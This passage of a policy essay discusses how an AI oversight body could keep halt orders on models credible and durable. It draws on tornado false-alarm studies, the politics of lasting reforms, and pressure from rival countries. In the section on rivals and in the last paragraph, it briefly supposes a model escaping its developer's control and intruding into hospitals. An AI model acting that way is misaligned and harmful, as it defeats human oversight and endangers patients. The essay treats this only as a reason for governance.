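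Because casualty figures don't show how people behaved, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a storm and asked what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet almost two thirds of those interviewed rated false alarms as very rare, when about three quarters of US tornado warnings in the preceding five years had been false. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. The researchers urge caution about their result, and note that much of the earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

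Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, contradict them. In the southeastern United States, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

The findings are too mixed to say how much trust an AI oversight body would lose from false alarms, but they do show that a warning system can survive a high rate of them. In the earlier worked example, about 85 in 100 first holds fell on safe models, which isn't much worse than the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings. But a false tornado warning usually takes up less than an hour of people's time, while a hold could take up two weeks.

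Even short interruptions add up. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties, but forecasters now warn smaller areas around the storm. An oversight body could similarly block one of a model's abilities instead of withdrawing the whole model.

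Tornado warnings also differ from halt orders because people are free to ignore them. A developer has to obey a halt order, so distrust would show up in other ways, such as late incident reports, users evading the block, or legislators willing to repeal the law. The oversight body should monitor these directly because, if Trainor and colleagues are right, people may change their behaviour without forming a worse opinion of the warnings, and an opinion poll could miss the damage.

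When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, many distinguished a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen from a warning that nobody should have issued. An oversight body should make the same distinction when it publishes the outcomes of its holds, and admit a mistake if it imposed a hold when the test result had not met the threshold.

### Giving people a reason to defend the rule

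In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to major US reforms after Congress passed them. He argues that reforms last when they change the politics around them, as people build businesses and careers on the new rules and would lose if the old ones returned. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted because airlines reorganised their routes for competition and Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but gave few groups a reason to keep the code simple, and Congress soon added new breaks.

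Biden's executive order was in force for less than 15 months, which gave few people time to depend on it. The testing agreements may have survived because they benefited both sides. Officials saw new models early, and developers got help from government specialists. This fits Patashnik's theory, though voluntary tests also survive more easily because they place little burden on developers.

A tripwire law could create three groups of supporters. The first is the evaluators, whose laboratories and jobs would depend on the levy that pays for testing. They would resist repeal. But they would also gain from more testing whether or not it was useful, so they should not set the thresholds.

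Insurers could cover customers' losses during a hold and charge less to a hospital that has a second supplier. They would need published thresholds and a record of past holds to set a price, so they would object if a government made either secret. American fire insurers showed a similar interest in safety testing when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. This is still speculative for AI because there have been too few holds to calculate a price.

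Developers are the most important group because they have the most to gain from repeal. A developer that has already paid for narrow shutdown controls and regular drills will not want competitors to avoid the expense. The law can strengthen this interest by rewarding the investment. For example, if a developer has proved in a drill that it can block a single ability, the law could require the oversight body to try that block first. Large developers might also support the law because small ones can't afford to comply, which is a reason to scale the duties to the danger of the model.

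An intervention can also be easier to reverse when its burdens arrive before its benefits. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and funded the expansion with a surcharge on better-off beneficiaries. They began paying before most of the benefits had started, and Congress repealed the expansion the next year. A tripwire law will be safer from repeal if hospitals and companies receive useful test results and incident warnings before the first halt.

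However, supporters can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. The institution and its funding should therefore be hard to abolish, but the thresholds should be easy to revise.

### When rivals carry on

Fear of rivals can weaken a measure before it takes effect. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

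A halt on one company also sends its customers elsewhere. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that during Italy's block, programmers could still use Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, which itself ran on OpenAI's technology. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, argues that the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly hurt people defending computer systems. Chinese models with weaker safeguards would probably catch up within months, and American export controls could not reach them. Allied governments also learned that Washington could cut off their access without warning.

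In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues more broadly against pauses, because even a limited slowdown requires each country to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals have done the same. Inspectors can't check an AI model the way they can count the centrifuges that enrich uranium. When the United States restricted chip exports, China developed its own supply. Amir prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring human approval for lethal force.

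Barnett agrees that a country slowing down alone may fall behind, but is more optimistic about inspection. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could therefore monitor large training runs if they acted soon. Waiting would make this harder, because chips will spread and the public will come to depend on AI. Amir is right that a finished model is hard to inspect, but Barnett's plan largely avoids that problem by monitoring training instead.

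The case against acting alone is strong for a long pause in development but weak for a short hold, because a 14-day hold on one model gives a foreign rival at most two weeks to gain ground. It also depends on the type of danger. Equally capable foreign models weaken the case for a halt over misuse, but they are no reason to leave a model running if it has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into hospitals.

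Italy's experience also suggests that unilateral halts need not be self-defeating. Italy acted alone, and OpenAI accepted its conditions within a month because the company wanted to serve Italian users. But those conditions were easy to meet. A developer would resist much harder if a country asked it to give up a valuable ability.

There are three ways to reduce the pressure from rivals:

| Approach | Pressure it relieves | What remains |
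|---|---|---|
| One rule for every developer selling in the country | Competitors can't keep selling a model with the same dangerous ability | Developers may gain customers abroad |
| Recognition by allies | A halted model can't simply move to a friendly country | Allies may disagree about the evidence or who is in charge |
| International agreement | Rival countries slow down together | Governments must allow inspections, and a later government may withdraw |

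The first is the easiest because a legislature can do it alone. When one model crosses a threshold, the oversight body should test comparable models within days, including foreign ones sold in the country. If the Commerce Department had done this in June 2026, it would have learned early whether other models could do what Fable 5 did.

Recognition should leave each ally free to decide whether to copy a halt, since otherwise one laboratory's mistake would spread to all of them. Each ally could receive the full test report and have a few days to decide. Aviation regulators act separately on shared evidence, and several grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

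An international agreement would relieve the most pressure but is the hardest to reach and keep. Inspections alone can't make one last. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of president. Governments could begin by promising to warn each other when a developer loses control of a model. This would meet Amir's condition that a restraint should benefit whoever adopts it, because a rival that received no warning might treat the model's intrusions as a deliberate attack.
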